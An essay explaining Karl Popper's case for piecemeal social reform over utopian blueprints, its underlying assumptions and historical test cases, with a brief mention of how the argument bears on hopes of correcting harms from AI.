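# Piecemeal reform versus utopian planning: Popper's argument, its assumptions and its use in debates about AI risk

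## The open society and the idea of learning from mistakes

Piecemeal social engineering is a method of political reform that the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) set out during the Second World War. A government picks a known evil, such as unemployment, changes one or a few institutions to reduce it, looks at the results and revises the changes. Popper preferred this to utopian engineering, the attempt to rebuild a whole society from a blueprint of an ideal state. His preference rested on a general view that people learn by guessing, finding out where the guess was wrong, and guessing again. He developed this view for physics before applying it to government.

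### Two books from wartime New Zealand

Popper grew up in Vienna, the son of a lawyer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, he trained as a cabinetmaker, worked as a volunteer with deprived children, took a doctorate in 1928 and qualified to teach mathematics and physics in schools. He became a Marxist in 1919, at sixteen, and had given up Marxism by July of that year.

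Popper drew his subject from what he later saw of Austrian politics. The democratic parties failed to hold back fascism in the 1920s and 1930s. The Marxists did not fight it and in effect welcomed it, because they believed they knew the course of history and that fascism was a necessary stage on the way to the collapse of capitalism.

In 1937 Popper moved to New Zealand to teach philosophy in Christchurch. China Heritage's *Erewhon & Its Enemies* quotes him as calling New Zealand the best-governed country in the world. In a preface to the second edition of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he recalled that he decided to write the book on the day in March 1938 when he heard of the invasion of Austria. He worked on it into 1943, and for most of that time nobody knew how the war would end. He mentioned neither Hitler nor the Nazis in it, but he intended it as a contribution to the war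 against them, as he explained in Der Spiegel's *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987).

The book began as a chapter of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper's work on the methods of the social sciences. He called the two works his "war effort", a phrase that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* takes from his autobiography. *The Poverty of Historicism* came out as articles in the journal *Economica* in 1944 and 1945, according to the Online Archive of California's listing of his papers, and as a book in 1957. Popper had moved from New Zealand to the London School of Economics in 1946, and he stayed in Britain for the rest of his career.

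### Conjecture and refutation

Popper was a fallibilist, meaning he believed that any belief or policy may be mistaken and that nobody can guarantee one in advance. He thought knowledge was still possible because people can find out that they are wrong, which is enough for knowledge to grow.

The example that impressed Popper most came from physics. Albert Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards heavy bodies, so a star whose light passes close to the sun should appear slightly out of place. By the standards of Newton's physics, this was highly improbable. The astronomer Arthur Eddington tested the prediction in 1919 and found that the light did bend. If it had not, Einstein's theory would have been false. Popper admired this risk of being proved false more than the success. He had also come to know the psychological theories of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, and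 he could think of no human behaviour that would contradict them. He thought it was a flaw that their defenders could explain everything.

Evidence can refute a universal law but can never prove one. No number of failed attempts proves that perpetual motion machines are impossible, since the next machine might run for ever, but a single genuine one would refute the claim. A theory that passes a severe test is therefore not proved, but it can stay in use until it fails a later test or somebody finds a better theory. Popper called this lesser kind of success corroboration. He called the general attitude critical rationalism, the view that knowledge grows when people propose answers and eliminate errors through criticism.

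Refutation is less automatic than this makes it sound. An instrument may be faulty or an observer biased, and Popper accepted that in practice a single conflicting observation is never enough to refute a theory. Somebody has to decide whether the observation counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he compared this decision to that of a jury, which settles a question of fact by following a procedure and whose verdict a later court may quash. The comparison matters for politics because the people judging a policy may well want different things from the result. Astronomers who measure the position of a star mostly want the same thing from the measurement, but a minister, the officials who run a new housing scheme and its tenants may not, and each will have a view on whether the scheme has failed.

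Popper's account of science has lost support. Many philosophers came to prefer the approach of Thomas Kuhn, who studied science through its history, and they criticised Popper for prescribing how scientists should work. His political argument can still hold, because it relies on two fairly modest premises from his philosophy of science, that people make mistakes they did not foresee and that criticism helps to find them.

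### Open and closed societies

Criticism depends on a society that permits it. In what Popper called a closed society, people live by the customs of the tribe or the collective and regard them with a kind of magical awe, as though nobody had made them or could change them. *Popper's Return Engagement*, in The National Interest, quotes a definition of the open society as the one in which individuals face personal decisions. Politically, this means a society whose members can criticise and change its institutions, and can remove their rulers, without violence.

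Popper found the first open society in Athens in the fifth century BCE, and he took Socrates, who questioned everybody, as its model citizen. The new freedom brought what Popper called the strain of civilisation. People who must decide things for themselves often feel isolated and anxious, and some long to return to the tribe. Popper read Plato's philosophy as an expression of that longing. Classicists objected that he relied on doubtful translations and missed the irony of the dialogues, and they did find errors in his scholarship, but the case for small reforms does not depend on his reading of Plato.

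It depends rather more on what Popper said about historicism. This is the belief that history obeys laws of development, and that the job of social science is to discover those laws and foretell the future. His shortest argument against it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, starts from the fact that what people know affects how their society develops. Nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. So nobody can predict how society will develop. The conclusion is broader than the premises allow, since they only reach those parts of the future that hang on new knowledge. (The number of pensioners in twenty years is a good deal easier to forecast than the next invention.)

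Popper did accept that a market economy has laws of supply and demand, and that a society may show a long trend towards more wealth or freedom. But a trend depends on conditions, and an epidemic or a new technology can end it. Astronomers can forecast far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, but no society is isolated and repetitive in this way.

Popper also thought that historicism did practical harm. In the 1930s clever people announced that totalitarianism was inevitable and asked whether anyone was naive enough to think democracy could last. He replied that such prophets may help bring about what they predict, because people who believe them stop resisting it. The belief is also comfortable, because someone who thinks that events will take their course whatever anyone does need not feel responsible for them.

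Historicism often goes together with holism, the view that a society can be understood only as a whole, not through its individual members. Popper objected most strongly to the moral version, in which the needs of the city, the race or the class come before those of living people. A reformer who thinks only the whole is real will want to change the whole, which is why Popper called utopian engineering holistic.

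Popper contrasted the prophet with the social engineer, by which he meant someone who designs or alters institutions using knowledge of their effects. He used the term neutrally, though it now suggests manipulation. A historicist asks what part a police force plays in history, and may answer that it protects freedom or that it is an instrument of class rule. The engineer asks which arrangements would make it protect freedom, and could also work out which would make it a weapon of class rule. Bailly's course notes, *Karl Popper's The Open Society and its Enemies, Chapters 1-3*, quote an economic example: a government with the right knowledge could avoid depressions or produce them. The same knowledge can be used for either purpose, and citizens have to choose the ends for themselves.

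Popper's piecemeal engineer also did not have to think of institutions as machines. Popper granted that people consciously design only a minority of institutions, and that the great majority have grown as unplanned results of human action.

### Removing rulers without bloodshed

Plato asked who should rule and answered that the best and wisest should. Popper thought that political philosophers had kept asking this question ever since and had changed only the answer. Marx, for instance, answered that the workers should rule. A fallibilist has reason to distrust the question itself, because any ruler will make mistakes, and a theory that only picks the right ruler offers no way to correct those mistakes.

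In 1945 Popper therefore asked how people can organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) asked the narrower question of how people can constitute a state so that they can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. The questions differ slightly, because a country that can reliably dismiss its government may still suffer lasting damage before election day. Limiting that damage requires something besides elections, and Popper did want institutions that balance the power of rulers against other powers.

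Popper later distinguished only two kinds of state, those in which people can get rid of a government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot. He called the first kind democracy and the second dictatorship, or tyranny. He did not much care about the labels, and wrote that if somebody swapped them, he would favour what that person called tyranny.

Popper treated elections as a safeguard against tyranny rather than as a source of truth. He denied that the people rule anywhere, since governments always do, and he did not claim that majorities are usually right. A majority can even vote for a dictator, and anyone who holds that the people have a right to rule will find it hard to explain why they may not do so. Popper's view avoids this problem because it doesn't rest on such a right. A citizen who loses a vote can accept the decision and still work to reverse it. For the same reason,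 Popper preferred a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people could work to change it peacefully, to the rule of a tyrant, however wise or benevolent.

Popper's theory of democracy connects to his theory of knowledge because it treats a government's programme as a conjecture about what will work. The people who live under the programme feel its effects, even if they could never have designed it. Popper liked to cite the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that all can judge a policy even though few can originate one. An election lets people act on that judgement, and the prospect of losing one gives a government a strong incentive to keep them content. After a defeat, the losing party has to ask what it got wrong.

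An election, though, is a less precise test than Eddington's measurement, which bore on one prediction of one theory. Voters judge everything a government did over several years with a single vote, so the result does not show which policy failed. Popper also worried that voters may not know whom to blame, and for this reason he opposed proportional representation, under which parties win seats in proportion to their votes. He thought this system produces coalitions in which no party is fully responsible for anything. A party that loses five or ten per cent of the vote can treat the loss as a temporary dip in popularity, and a leader whom most voters have rejected may stay in office with the help of a small coalition partner.

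Popper wanted two large parties, as in Britain and the United States. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he ignored how rarely one American party controls the presidency and both chambers of Congress, so that even with two large parties, voters have trouble assigning blame. His electoral advice is weaker than the idea behind it, that people can correct a government only if they can tell what it is responsible for.

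Elections also hold only part of the state to account. In 1988 Popper conceded that it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to hold civil servants accountable. He also recognized that even good institutions depend on the people who run them, and compared institutions to fortresses, which need both a sound design and people to man them.

An open society can correct its mistakes, but this doesn't settle whether it should reform itself in small steps, since voters who can dismiss a government can also elect one that promises to remake everything. The argument for small reforms also makes assumptions about the society that carries them out, and Popper's own case against prophecy gives a reason to ask whether they hold. If societies keep changing, the lesson of one reform may be out of date by the time the next one begins.

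The answers also matter for artificial intelligence (AI). Some people respond to warnings about AI with a hope much like Popper's, that when the technology does harm, people will notice and correct it. Does that hope need the same assumptions? The hardest case for it may be a harm that nobody can point to on any given day, such as gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that some researchers fear.

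## Popper's case for small reforms over blueprints

Popper made his case for piecemeal reform several times in the 1940s. An early version is his 1940 lecture *Ideal and Reality in Society*, and he reused much of its wording in chapter 9 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. The software blogger leontrolski (2022) reprinted the lecture in *Karl Popper on rewrites* as a warning to programmers who want to tear down a working system and build a perfect one. In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper wrote more about what a government can learn from a reform. In *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, Popper (1948) explained why people who disagree about ideals end up fighting.

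### The argument for a blueprint

Popper first set out the case for utopian planning, and he made it sound reasonable. On this view, an action is rational only if it serves some end. Many ends are really means to something further. For example, a government may build a railway so that two towns can trade, and want them to trade so that people there will live better. Someone who pursues only the nearer aim may work against the further one without noticing. A politician who wants to act rationally must therefore first settle the final end, which is the ideal state, at least in broad outline. He can then plan how to reach it, and should act only once he has a plan. By this reasoning, a minister who reduces unemployment without any picture of the society he is aiming at is not acting rationally.

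Popper accepted the first premise, that people can judge whether an action is rational only in relation to some end. But he denied that the end has to be a distant state of society. Feeding people who are hungry now is also an end, and a government can judge its measures by whether they achieve it. He added that anyone who cares about happiness and misery must count a policy's immediate effects as well as its distant ones. The people who live while a new society is being built matter as much as those who will live in it once it is finished. If one generation may suffer for the sake of the next, then by the same reasoning the next may suffer for the one after it.

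This reply shows that a government can act rationally without a blueprint. It doesn't show that a blueprint does harm, since a government might feed the hungry today while also working towards an ideal state. Popper therefore needed further arguments against his target, the view that a government must rebuild society as a whole. He did not claim that ideals are unattainable. He pointed out that people had once dismissed the idea of a state that keeps the peace among its citizens, and in the 1940 lecture he called the prevention of war between states "not even a very difficult problem". He even allowed his piecemeal reformer to keep a blueprint in mind and to hope for perfection one day.

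### Power, complaints and a changing aim

Rebuilding a society seriously disrupts many people's lives for a long time. *The Open Society as an Enemy* (Alexander, 2024) gives the examples of someone whose house is in the way and someone whose local mill has to close. To continue despite this disruption, a government needs strong central power held by a few people, and Popper expected this to lead to dictatorship, though perhaps a benevolent one.

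A benevolent dictator still has to find out whether his measures do what he intended, and people who are afraid of him won't tell him. Popper thought that a dictator with a blueprint would be even worse informed, because his project produces many more complaints. Some are unreasonable, and he can't halt the work for every one, so he comes to treat complaints as obstacles and silences reasonable critics along with the rest. Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on the argument of *The Poverty of Historicism*, adds that the planner finds it easier to govern people who think alike, and uses education and propaganda to bring this about. Nobody can then discover what people really think, so the planner loses knowledge as he gains power.

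Popper made an exception for a democracy defending itself against attack. It can take very broad measures without suppressing criticism, whereas a country preparing to attack others has to suppress it. He presumably had wartime Britain in mind. The exception suggests that the danger comes as much from the lack of consent as from the size of the change, since a government whose citizens support what it is doing has fewer critics to silence.

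Building a new society would also take generations, so its founders would have to hand the work to successors, who may want something else. In that case, the sacrifices people made for the first plan would have been for nothing. Alexander compares the task with building London's Elizabeth Line, a single railway in a rich country. Planners first proposed it in 1919, Parliament approved it in 2008, and it opened to passengers in 2022.

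The same can happen without any change of leader. A time of reconstruction is a time of upheaval, Popper argued, and in an upheaval people change their minds about what is worth having. If the planners revise the ideal halfway, the steps they have already taken may lead away from the new one, and they run the same risk again with every revision. Even a planner who never wavers will find it hard to say whether a given step brings a very distant ideal any closer. (A government that wants fewer people out of work can count them.)

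The utopian can escape this difficulty if there is one unchanging ideal and there are rational methods for finding both it and the best way to reach it. Popper thought there was no rational method for choosing ends. A planner can't learn from social science which ideal state to build, just as a scientist can't learn from physics whether to build a plough or an atomic bomb. People who disagree about ideal states therefore differ much as religions do. Followers of different religions can at least live side by side if they agree to, but two blueprints for one society can't both be carried out, so each planner has to win the others over or crush them. Because the plan needs the same aim for decades, the winner must keep suppressing rival ideals long after his victory.

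This argument also seems to apply to Popper's own aims. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, objects that if science cannot establish any end, it cannot establish that reducing suffering is a better end than building an ideal state. Popper would need a broader idea of reason to defend his choice, and Cornelissen argues that Popper's philosophy does not allow for one. He adds that Plato, unlike Popper, believed reason could find the ideal.

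Popper had conceded part of this in Brussels, where he said that his own preference for argument over violence rested on an "irrational faith" in reasonableness, and that people can argue usefully about ends even though they can't prove them. But if they can argue about ends, they can argue about ideal states, and the contrast he wanted becomes one of degree. His argument therefore depends on the claim that arguments about present evils end in agreement more often than arguments about ideals do. This seems plausible to me from everyday experience, but it is a claim about how people behave and may be false in some places and times.

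### What nobody knows about a whole society

Popper's main objection to utopian planning was that planners do not know enough. Anyone redesigning a whole society has to foresee how all the changes will work together. This knowledge comes from experience, and nobody has experience of rebuilding a society. Popper wrote in 1940 that the sociology needed for such planning was "simply non-existent".

The utopian can reasonably reply that people will never gain the experience unless somebody tries. He can add that the trial has to be large, because an experiment in socialism confined to one factory or village reveals little while everything around it still runs on other principles.

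Popper agreed with utopian planners that a trial in one isolated village would reveal little about reforming a whole society. But he thought they had overlooked another kind of small experiment, in which a government changes one institution in an ordinary society and leaves the others as they are. A new tax or penal law, for example, affects the whole country without remodelling it. Such an experiment is small because it changes few institutions, though it may affect millions of people. Popper counted private actions as experiments too. A grocer who opens a shop learns something about what people want to buy, and Popper believed that all knowledge of social conditions comes from experience of this sort.

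By contrast, people learn very little from large experiments. Suppose a government changes who owns the land, how schools teach and how courts work within a year, and the harvest then fails. The cause may be any of these changes or the weather. According to Knowt, Popper also saw a moral obstacle to learning from very big mistakes, because people find it hard to criticise an action that has cost many lives. Those who have made sacrifices for a plan become attached to it, and powerful people come to depend on its success.

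Utopian planners also soon have to improvise. If a ministry abolishes private shops and bread stops reaching the towns, it has to act within a week, whether or not the blueprint covers the problem. Popper called the result "unplanned planning". The planners end up making small corrections, as piecemeal reformers do, but in a hurry and in response to problems they did not expect.

Planners may also blame the people when a plan fails. If citizens do not behave as the new society requires, the government can try to mould them until they do. Popper objected that this makes the plan impossible to test, since planners can explain any failure by saying that the citizens are not ready for it.

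He then argued that the new society is bound to have faults, because its builders lacked experience. If they repair the faults one by one, they are using the piecemeal method after all, and the upheaval was unnecessary. If they pull everything down and start again, they will meet the same difficulty. But the need for small repairs doesn't show that the upheaval was unnecessary. Small repairs may achieve more after a sweeping change than they could have before it, much as a family may do better to move house and redecorate than to keep patching the old one. Alexander's alternative, in which a government tackles a group of connected problems together, starts from a possibility of this kind.

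### Engineers, coffins and chandeliers

Popper argued that large-scale planning works only after piecemeal work has supplied the experience, and only within the range of that experience. A utopian can point to engineers, who design entire factories on paper before construction begins, but Popper answered that they can do so because they or their predecessors have already made all kinds of mistakes. A new engine contains many small improvements to older engines, and the manufacturer still builds a model and adjusts it before going into production.

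The comparison with engineers implies that social reformers might one day earn the right to plan on a larger scale, just as engineers earned the right to plan whole factories. Cornelissen notes that Popper repeatedly left this possibility open, with phrases such as "at present" and "until we have more experience".

Alexander makes the same point about the word "cannot". Popper wrote that people cannot have the knowledge a utopian planner needs because they have too little practice at such planning. But a person who has never been in the water cannot swim, and she may still be able to learn. Read this way, Popper's argument shows only that utopian engineering needs certain conditions. The leaders have to be skilful and well-meaning, their successors have to keep to the plan, and the planners have to know what people want now and will want later. Alexander thinks the last condition matters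 most, since every society needs capable leaders and has to see long projects through.

Alexander nevertheless believes that Popper was right, citing what happened when the Soviet Union tried to direct an entire economy in great detail. In one of two examples he takes from *Pandora's Box*, a 1992 BBC documentary series, planners predicted how many people would die in a year and told funeral directors how many coffins to make. If the plan called for 1,000 coffins in an area and only 800 people died, the workshops still had to make all 1,000. Somebody on the spot could have seen that the wood was better used elsewhere, but the plan didn't let them act on that judgement, and by the time the central planners heard and sent new orders, it would have been too late.

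In the other example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in 1957 that sofas were getting bigger and chandeliers so heavy that they might pull loose from the ceiling. Planners measured a factory's success by how much raw material it used, and the easiest way to use more was to make everything larger. Khrushchev proposed attaching prices to goods, but the planners were to set them.

The coffins are better evidence for Popper than the chandeliers. They suggest that the missing knowledge was scattered among people in particular places and went out of date quickly, so more practice at the centre would not have supplied it. Cornelissen reports that Popper made a version of this point in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he argued that nobody can gather in one place all the knowledge that a plan for a whole society requires. This is a stronger objection than lack of practice, because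 it would still hold after a century of trying. The chandeliers show a problem with incentives, since the factory managers knew that nobody wanted such heavy chandeliers but had no reason to act on it.

The Soviet case is a limited test. Alexander attributes part of the failure to the leaders' political paranoia, and Popper's argument explains why it is hard to say how large a part. The Soviet government changed so much at once that nobody can cleanly separate the effects of ignorance from those of terror. Repeated failure also can't prove that no planner will ever succeed. But utopians can no longer say that nobody has tried, and they have to explain how they would handle problems like the coffins differently.

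### How a small reform corrects itself

The piecemeal reformer looks for the greatest and most urgent evils and attacks them directly. Popper's examples in chapter 9 were health and unemployment insurance, arbitration courts, budgets designed to prevent a depression, and educational reform. In Brussels he added a minimum income for everybody to fight poverty directly, and hospitals and medical schools to fight disease. These are substantial proposals, and Popper set no upper limit on how large a reform could be, which raises the question of whether piecemeal reform can be distinguished from utopian planning at all.

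Popper saw several advantages in piecemeal reform. A government can start at once, without first designing an ideal state. People who suffer from an evil can report it, and others can hardly claim that they would want to change places with them. A plan for a single institution is simple enough for many people to judge. If it goes wrong, the damage is limited, and because less is at stake, opponents are more willing to compromise. Popper hoped that parliaments could then carry out reforms by argument instead of the force that a blueprint would need.

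Popper also thought that politicians should expect and look for the unwelcome effects of their reforms, because every reform has some. He wrote that they would bring scientific method into politics if they began to search for their mistakes instead of explaining them away, as they usually do.

Popper listed unemployment insurance as an example without elaborating, but an invented case shows how the method would work. Suppose that workers fall behind with their rent soon after they lose their jobs. The government sets up a fund, and workers and employers pay a little into it every week. Anyone who has paid in for a year and then loses a job receives half their former wage for up to six months. Before the scheme starts, the ministry writes down that it expects rent arrears among the unemployed to fall by half and the contributions to cover the cost. It also writes down what would count as failure,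 such as people taking much longer to find new work.

Two years later the ministry compares the results with its forecast. Arrears have fallen by half, as predicted, and people find work about as quickly as before. But the fund is running out of money. Its clerks discover that some factories dismiss their workers every winter and take them back in spring, leaving the fund to pay them in between. Dockers also complain to the clerks. Employers hire them by the day, so few ever complete a full year of contributions, and the people who are out of work most often get nothing.

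The ministry keeps the scheme and changes two rules. Factories that often dismiss workers now pay more into the fund, and dockers qualify after fewer weeks. Two years later, the fund is solvent and most dockers can claim. But some factories have begun to hire through agents so that the dismissals no longer count against them, and the ministry has to reconsider the rules.

The country never had to decide whether it wanted socialism. A socialist may have supported the fund as a first step and a conservative to prevent something worse, and both could read the same figures afterwards. The reform also worked better after the correction, although nobody had thought of the dockers at the start.

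### Six assumptions

The invented scheme worked because its circumstances were favorable. It relied on six assumptions, most of which Popper mentioned as advantages of small reforms. The method also depends on them, so if one fails, a step of the method fails too. A blueprint is not necessarily better in such cases, since a government that cannot trace the effects of one change is unlikely to trace the effects of a hundred.

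The government has to choose which evil to tackle first, so people must be able to agree on which evils are most urgent without agreeing on an ideal society. Employers and unions may both accept that unemployment is harmful but disagree about whether it matters more than rising prices. If they cannot settle this by argument, the government has to impose its choice or do nothing. Popper's warning that disputes over ends lead to force would then apply to small reforms too.

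When the ministry compared the results with its forecast, it relied on the assumption of visibility, which is that a reform's effects can be observed and traced to the reform in time to act. Arrears might have fallen because trade was picking up, in which case the ministry would have wrongly credited the fund. Changing one institution at a time makes this mistake less likely, but other parts of society keep changing too. Some effects may also appear too late to act on. If the fund slowly discouraged people from learning new trades, the harm might take twenty years to appear in any figures.

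Those results can inform the next round only if the problem and its causes are reasonably stable. If cranes had replaced most of the dockers in the meantime, the new rule would have solved a problem that no longer existed. One of Popper's objections to blueprints was that aims change during the years it takes to build them. Small reforms are quicker, which gives them some protection, but only if each round of trial and correction ends before the problem changes.

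Reforming insurance while leaving everything else alone depends on separability, meaning that each institution can be improved without changing the others. Suppose insurance helps people back into work only where there are also offices that match them with employers. A government that tried insurance alone would see it fail and drop it, and might later do the same with the offices, although the two together would have succeeded. Popper believed that people learn to fit an institution in among the others by altering one at a time, but they cannot learn this from single changes if the benefit appears only when two institutions change together. Of the six assumptions, this one helps advocates of larger plans most if it fails.

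Correction depends on reversibility, the assumption that a mistaken reform can be undone or repaired without excessive harm or expense. Popper said that when a small reform goes wrong, the damage is not very great and readjustment not very difficult. A ministry can change an insurance fund's contribution rate within months, but the fund as a whole is harder to undo once families have stopped saving because they count on it. Popper thought that powerful interests gather around a utopian plan and protect it from criticism. People with a stake in an insurance fund, including the clerks who run it, can protect it in the same way.

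Finally, responsiveness is the assumption that those with power act on criticism, or can be replaced if they do not. A minister who is friendly with the factory owners could ignore the clerks' report, and the fund would go on paying their workers every winter even though everyone in the ministry knew why. Popper's remedy was the next election, but dockers are few, and voters who are otherwise content with the government may keep it in office without ever hearing about the docks.

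## Whether piecemeal and utopian reform can be told apart

An unemployment fund is clearly a piecemeal reform, but many changes people argue about are harder to classify. A government that takes over the country's hospitals is in a sense reforming one institution, but it also changes the working life of nearly every doctor and nurse.

In *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper himself asked whether piecemeal and utopian reform really differ, since he had set no limit on the scope of piecemeal reform. He declined to draw an exact line between them. Cornelissen points out that Popper was stricter about science, where he offered a criterion for separating it from pseudo-science. Without a similar criterion in politics, it is hard to know which reforms his warning against utopian planning covers.

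Popper's writings suggest four possible marks of a utopian reform: it is too large, it follows a blueprint, it aims at an ideal rather than at removing an evil, or its planners refuse to correct it. Definitions tend to combine such features. The dictionary entry *piecemeal social engineering*, for instance, describes Popper's method as small-scale, incremental and continuously amended. But a reform can easily have one feature and lack another.

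### How large is too large

Popper allowed that piecemeal reform could be far-reaching. He gave constitutional reform as an example and added that piecemeal methods may change the class structure of society. He also accepted that a series of reforms might share one general tendency, such as towards more equal incomes.

Britain became a democracy largely through a series of reform acts. In 1832 Parliament gave the vote to more middle-class men. Lord John Russell, who had introduced the bill, later declared the settlement final and earned the nickname "Finality Jack". But more acts followed, and by 1928 nearly all adults could vote. Murkens, in *Unintended Democracy*, quotes the lawyer Albert Venn Dicey, who wrote in 1905 that the English constitution had become "something like a democracy" well before 1900. Murkens also warns against reading a smooth transition into these events, and Russell's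 mistake supports that warning. Each act was limited, but together they replaced one political order with another that Russell had not intended.

A small project can also be utopian. In 1825 the manufacturer Robert Owen bought a village in Indiana, called it New Harmony and invited settlers to live by his plan for a new kind of society. Several hundred came, and the experiment collapsed within about two years.

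Popper set a rough upper limit on the size of a piecemeal reform, though he didn't measure it in people or money. Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes his remark that a piecemeal reformer avoids changes so complex that it becomes "impossible for him to disentangle causes and effects". Another dictionary entry, *Piecemeal Reform*, adds that people must be able to correct the consequences. A reform is then small if the people making it can still find and correct its mistakes. This makes good sense, and it explains why a country with reliable statistics can make bigger reforms than one without them. But nobody can tell whether a reform is small without first knowing how well people could correct it, so size is no longer a separate test.

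### Reformers with and without a blueprint

Popper's piecemeal reformer may have an ideal society in mind, and Popper had something like one himself. In *Open Nationalism*, Wilkie (2009) describes the open society as the ideal at one end of a continuum, with the closed society at the other.

*The Politics of Democracy*, a 1951 review, reports that Popper counted Karl Marx as a utopian engineer, although Marx professed to dislike utopianism. Marx expected history to create the forms of the new society, so he discouraged research into how anyone would run it. He therefore had almost no blueprint for that society, even though he was Popper's most important modern utopian.

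Popper noted in *The Open Society* that Lenin found nothing in Marx to help him with practical economics after the Bolsheviks took power in 1917. Lenin's government requisitioned grain and suppressed private trade, and when this failed it brought back a limited market in 1921 under the New Economic Policy. Popper insisted that this policy, and even the later five-year plans, had nothing to do with Marx's theory. In his account, early Soviet policy looks much like trial and error on a very large scale.

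Plato is also hard to classify, because he wrote plans for two different societies. In the *Republic*, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of Popper's reading, he devised a system to stop all political and social change. In the *Laws*, a later dialogue, three old men plan a colony on Crete, down to the number of households (5,040). The 1995 article *Piecemeal Reform in Plato's Laws* argues that Popper overlooked this more modest plan, and that his categories of piecemeal and utopian reform fit Plato badly once it is taken into account.

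In the *Laws*, Plato does let officials use experience to correct the details of festivals and sacrifices each year for about ten years. After that the rules are fixed, and the citizens may change them only if all the officials, the whole people and every oracle agree. The article is right that this Plato is more worldly than the one Popper attacked, but the near-total ban on change still supports Popper's suspicions about Plato's ultimate aim.

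Constitutions are blueprints almost by definition. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were supposed to revise the existing arrangements between the American states, but they wrote a new plan of government in under four months. They included an amendment procedure that left most of the plan open to correction, and the states approved ten amendments by the end of 1791. However, the delegates barred any amendment before 1808 that would affect the provision protecting the slave trade, one of the worst in the document.

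Working without a blueprint doesn't by itself make reformers careful learners, as California's experience shows. Kousser reports that plans for a convention to rewrite the state's constitution collapsed before the end of 2010. Interest groups and legislators, often with opposing goals, instead pursued five separate amendments. Each was a piecemeal reform in the ordinary sense. But rival groups pursuing separate measures have no particular reason to check how those measures work together, and Kousser finds both costs and benefits in this approach.

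### Evils and ideals

Popper also told reformers to fight evils rather than pursue ideals, but people can usually describe the same reform either way. William Beveridge's 1942 report, the plan behind much of Britain's welfare state, named Disease as one of five giants to defeat. It also assumed that there would be a comprehensive health service for everybody. When the National Health Service opened in July 1948, one supporter could correctly have said that it ended the misery of people who could not pay a doctor, and another that it realised an ideal of equal care. A revolutionary who wants to abolish hunger and exploitation is also fighting evils.

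Popper granted in *The Poverty of Historicism* that piecemeal engineers may pursue almost any end, including the concentration of power in a few hands, and that their work may have totalitarian as well as liberal tendencies. A government could take away a minority's rights one decree at a time, waiting after each to see how the public reacts. It would be working in small steps and learning from the results, but for a vile purpose.

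The advice to proceed piecemeal is separate from the advice to start with evils. Popper joined them for a practical reason. Shearmur explains in *The Political Thought of Karl Popper* (1996) that Popper hoped the aims of politics would come from a social consensus on which evils people can remedy. Such a consensus would help people choose what to work on, but it doesn't give them a way to tell piecemeal methods of reform from utopian ones.

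### Readiness to revise

Popper concluded that in practice the two approaches differ more in caution and preparedness for surprises than in scale. The utopian has "decided beforehand that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary" (quoted by Cornelissen), while the piecemeal reformer keeps an open mind about how far the reform will have to go.

Jeremy Shearmur, who was Popper's assistant for about eight years in the 1970s, reads Popper sympathetically. In *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems* (2023), he stresses that decision-makers need effective criticism of what has gone wrong. On this reading, Popper was recommending a method for handling mistakes, and a large reform can follow it.

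The National Health Service, for example, took over most of Britain's hospitals on a single day, but it built on health insurance that many workers had held since before the First World War and on the emergency hospital service of the Second World War. It soon cost more than the government had forecast. In 1951 ministers brought in charges for dentures and spectacles, and Aneurin Bevan, the minister who had created the service, resigned from the cabinet in protest. Prescription charges followed in 1952. People could see the problem, argue about it in public and change the rules.

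The abolition of slavery is harder to classify. An act of 1833 ended slavery in most British colonies and applied to about 800,000 people. Its supporters had decided beforehand that complete abolition was possible and necessary, which is very nearly Popper's description of a utopian. They did not treat abolition as a conjecture, and would not have proposed to bring slavery back if sugar exports had collapsed. But they were attacking a single institution and a concrete evil, as a piecemeal reformer would.

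They did revise the means. The act made former slaves work for their old owners as "apprentices" for up to six years. Campaigners exposed how harshly the owners used this power, and the colonies ended the arrangement in 1838, two years early. It seems, then, that a piecemeal reformer must be ready to revise measures and forecasts but may hold some moral aims fixed. But a utopian may also regard his ideal as settled and every step towards it as open to correction.

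It also matters who is ready to change course. In March 1921 the Soviet Communist Party's congress replaced grain requisitioning with a tax, the first step of the New Economic Policy, and banned organised factions within the party. Lenin had changed his mind about a failed policy, but the ban made it harder for anyone to tell him about later failures. A ruler's flexibility is a poor substitute for critics who can make him listen, because it may not last.

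Shearmur doubts that existing institutions, even in democracies, carry useful criticism from ordinary citizens to policymakers. He means reasoned objections to particular proposals, not expressions of feeling. If he is right, some reforms in open societies are harder to revise than Popper would have liked, and they differ from utopian planning only in degree.

### A kind of reform that must fail

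Popper called the holistic method dangerous and, according to Knowt, also impossible, because its planners always end up improvising. This raises the question of what he was warning against, since a method that nobody can carry out cannot have ruined a country.

Herbert Marcuse, a philosopher of the Frankfurt School, made a similar complaint in *Historical Laws* (1959). While reading Popper, he often asked himself who had ever held the theory that Popper was so efficiently destroying, and often he could not identify anyone. In *Karl Popper over de betere wereld*, the political theorist Wissenburg finds that the critique of utopianism is both a foundation of Popper's political thought and a problem within it.

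Popper's case against utopian engineering may be true only by definition, whatever the historical evidence. If utopian engineering means changing the whole of society at once, it is impossible. If it means refusing to learn from mistakes, it goes badly because the planners never correct their errors.

Defenders can fall into the same habit. Econlib objects that the serious flaws of American health care came from the kind of piecemeal engineering Popper described. A Popperian could answer that those reformers kept adding programmes without going back to mend the earlier ones, and so were not using his method. This may well be true, but it needs evidence from the record of what the reformers checked and changed. Otherwise defenders could call reforms piecemeal only when they succeed.

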